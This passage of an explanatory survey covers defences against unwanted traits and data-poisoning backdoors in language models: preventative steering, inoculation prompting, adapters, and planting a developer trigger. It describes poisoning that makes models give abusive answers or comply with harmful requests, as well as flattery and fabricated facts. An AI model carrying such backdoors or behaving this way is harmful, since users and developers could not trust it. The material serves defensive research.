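Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, does something similar inside the network. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure. The developer collects responses that show an unwanted trait and responses that show its opposite, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. This gives a vector $v$. During fine-tuning, the developer adds it to the activations $h$ of one layer:

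$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector. Grant and colleagues found that ordinary training on the unwanted data pushed the activations further along $v$, and that adding the vector reversed this push.

The researchers compared the two methods on responses written by a model playing an "evil" character. A judge scored the trained models from 0 to 100 for how evil their answers were. To measure side effects, the researchers also wrote the training responses in capitals and checked how much of this harmless habit the models learned.

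| Training | Score after moderate data | Score after intense data | Capital letters in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8% |

Stronger settings blocked the evil character almost completely, but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. Random vectors of the same length barely helped, so the developer has to know which trait to prevent. Steering could also reduce a trait the model already had. In a second round of training on the intense data, steering lowered the model's score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7 points.

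Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker suppression of two other traits, flattering the user and making up facts. At the highest strength they tried, making up facts still scored at least 70% on all three models. Steering against making up facts also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. For one model, compliance on a standard test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Steering against flattery raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9% on another model. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single run.

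Neither Grant and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested deliberately poisoned data with a trigger. Their datasets openly display the trait, which makes it possible to compute a vector for it. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden backdoor does has no obvious way to compute one.

### The instruction as a new trigger

After inoculation prompting, a model can still produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asks for it. The added instruction then works much like a trigger installed by the developer. Riché and colleagues found that related prompts can also bring the behaviour back, including prompts that share keywords with the instruction or even forbid what it asked for.

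Their alternative uses two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The developer trains the first on the unwanted behaviour alone, freezes it and attaches it to the model. The developer then trains the second on the flawed data and keeps only that one. This method created fewer and weaker accidental triggers. It also worked for behaviour that no instruction could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know. Across nine experiments, all on undesirable data, the adapters offered the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much.

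Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use a small clean subset instead. In their data, 95% of the samples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% show only the wanted one. They add the inoculation instruction to the mixed samples, pair the clean ones with varied ordinary prompts, and repeat the clean ones until they make up a quarter of the training data. In six experiments, this reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation prompting did and preserved more of the wanted one.

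This study compares keeping flawed samples with discarding them. A model trained only on the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait. Training longer on the same few samples helped, but made many responses so poor that the researchers excluded them. A model trained on 20 times as many clean samples did slightly better than the new method, so keeping flawed data is most useful when clean data are scarce. The method still needs a detector to choose the clean subset. Mistaking flawed samples for clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common, while the opposite mistake did little harm. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used only undesirable data too.

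### Planting a second backdoor

Other training methods target deliberate poison. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses, so that a trigger made the model produce abusive responses. In their defence, the developer adds four more triggers, each to 1% of the data, and pairs each with a string of random words. This is meant to make the network process the attacker's trigger in the same way as the developer's. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean samples, with and without the four known triggers, so that it learns to give the normal response instead of the random words.

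The table shows attack success rates without a defence, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 samples, and after the full defence.

| Trigger | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% / 80.3% / 0.9% | 48.6% / 30.7% / 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% / 94.5% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 79.8% / 0.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% / 91.3% / 0.5% | 82.1% / 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Writing style | 83.5% / 1.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 7.3% / 0.0% |

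The defended Qwen3-8B gave good answers to 77–81% of prompts without a trigger, compared with 78–85% for the poisoned models and 90% for a model trained on clean data. The defence trains the model to answer normally when a prompt contains one of the developer's triggers, but Kim and Lee didn't measure whether its answers to prompts with the attacker's triggers were good as well as polite.

Iwahana and colleagues also plant a backdoor and then train it away, but their backdoor has the same goal as the attacker's. They tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, using 200 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones. Different triggers with this goal changed the network's later activations in similar directions. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.8 to 1 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Training the model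 to refuse harmful requests that contained the known trigger also substantially weakened the unknown one. Unlike Kim and Lee's use of random words, this method assumes that the developer knows what the attacker wants the model to do.
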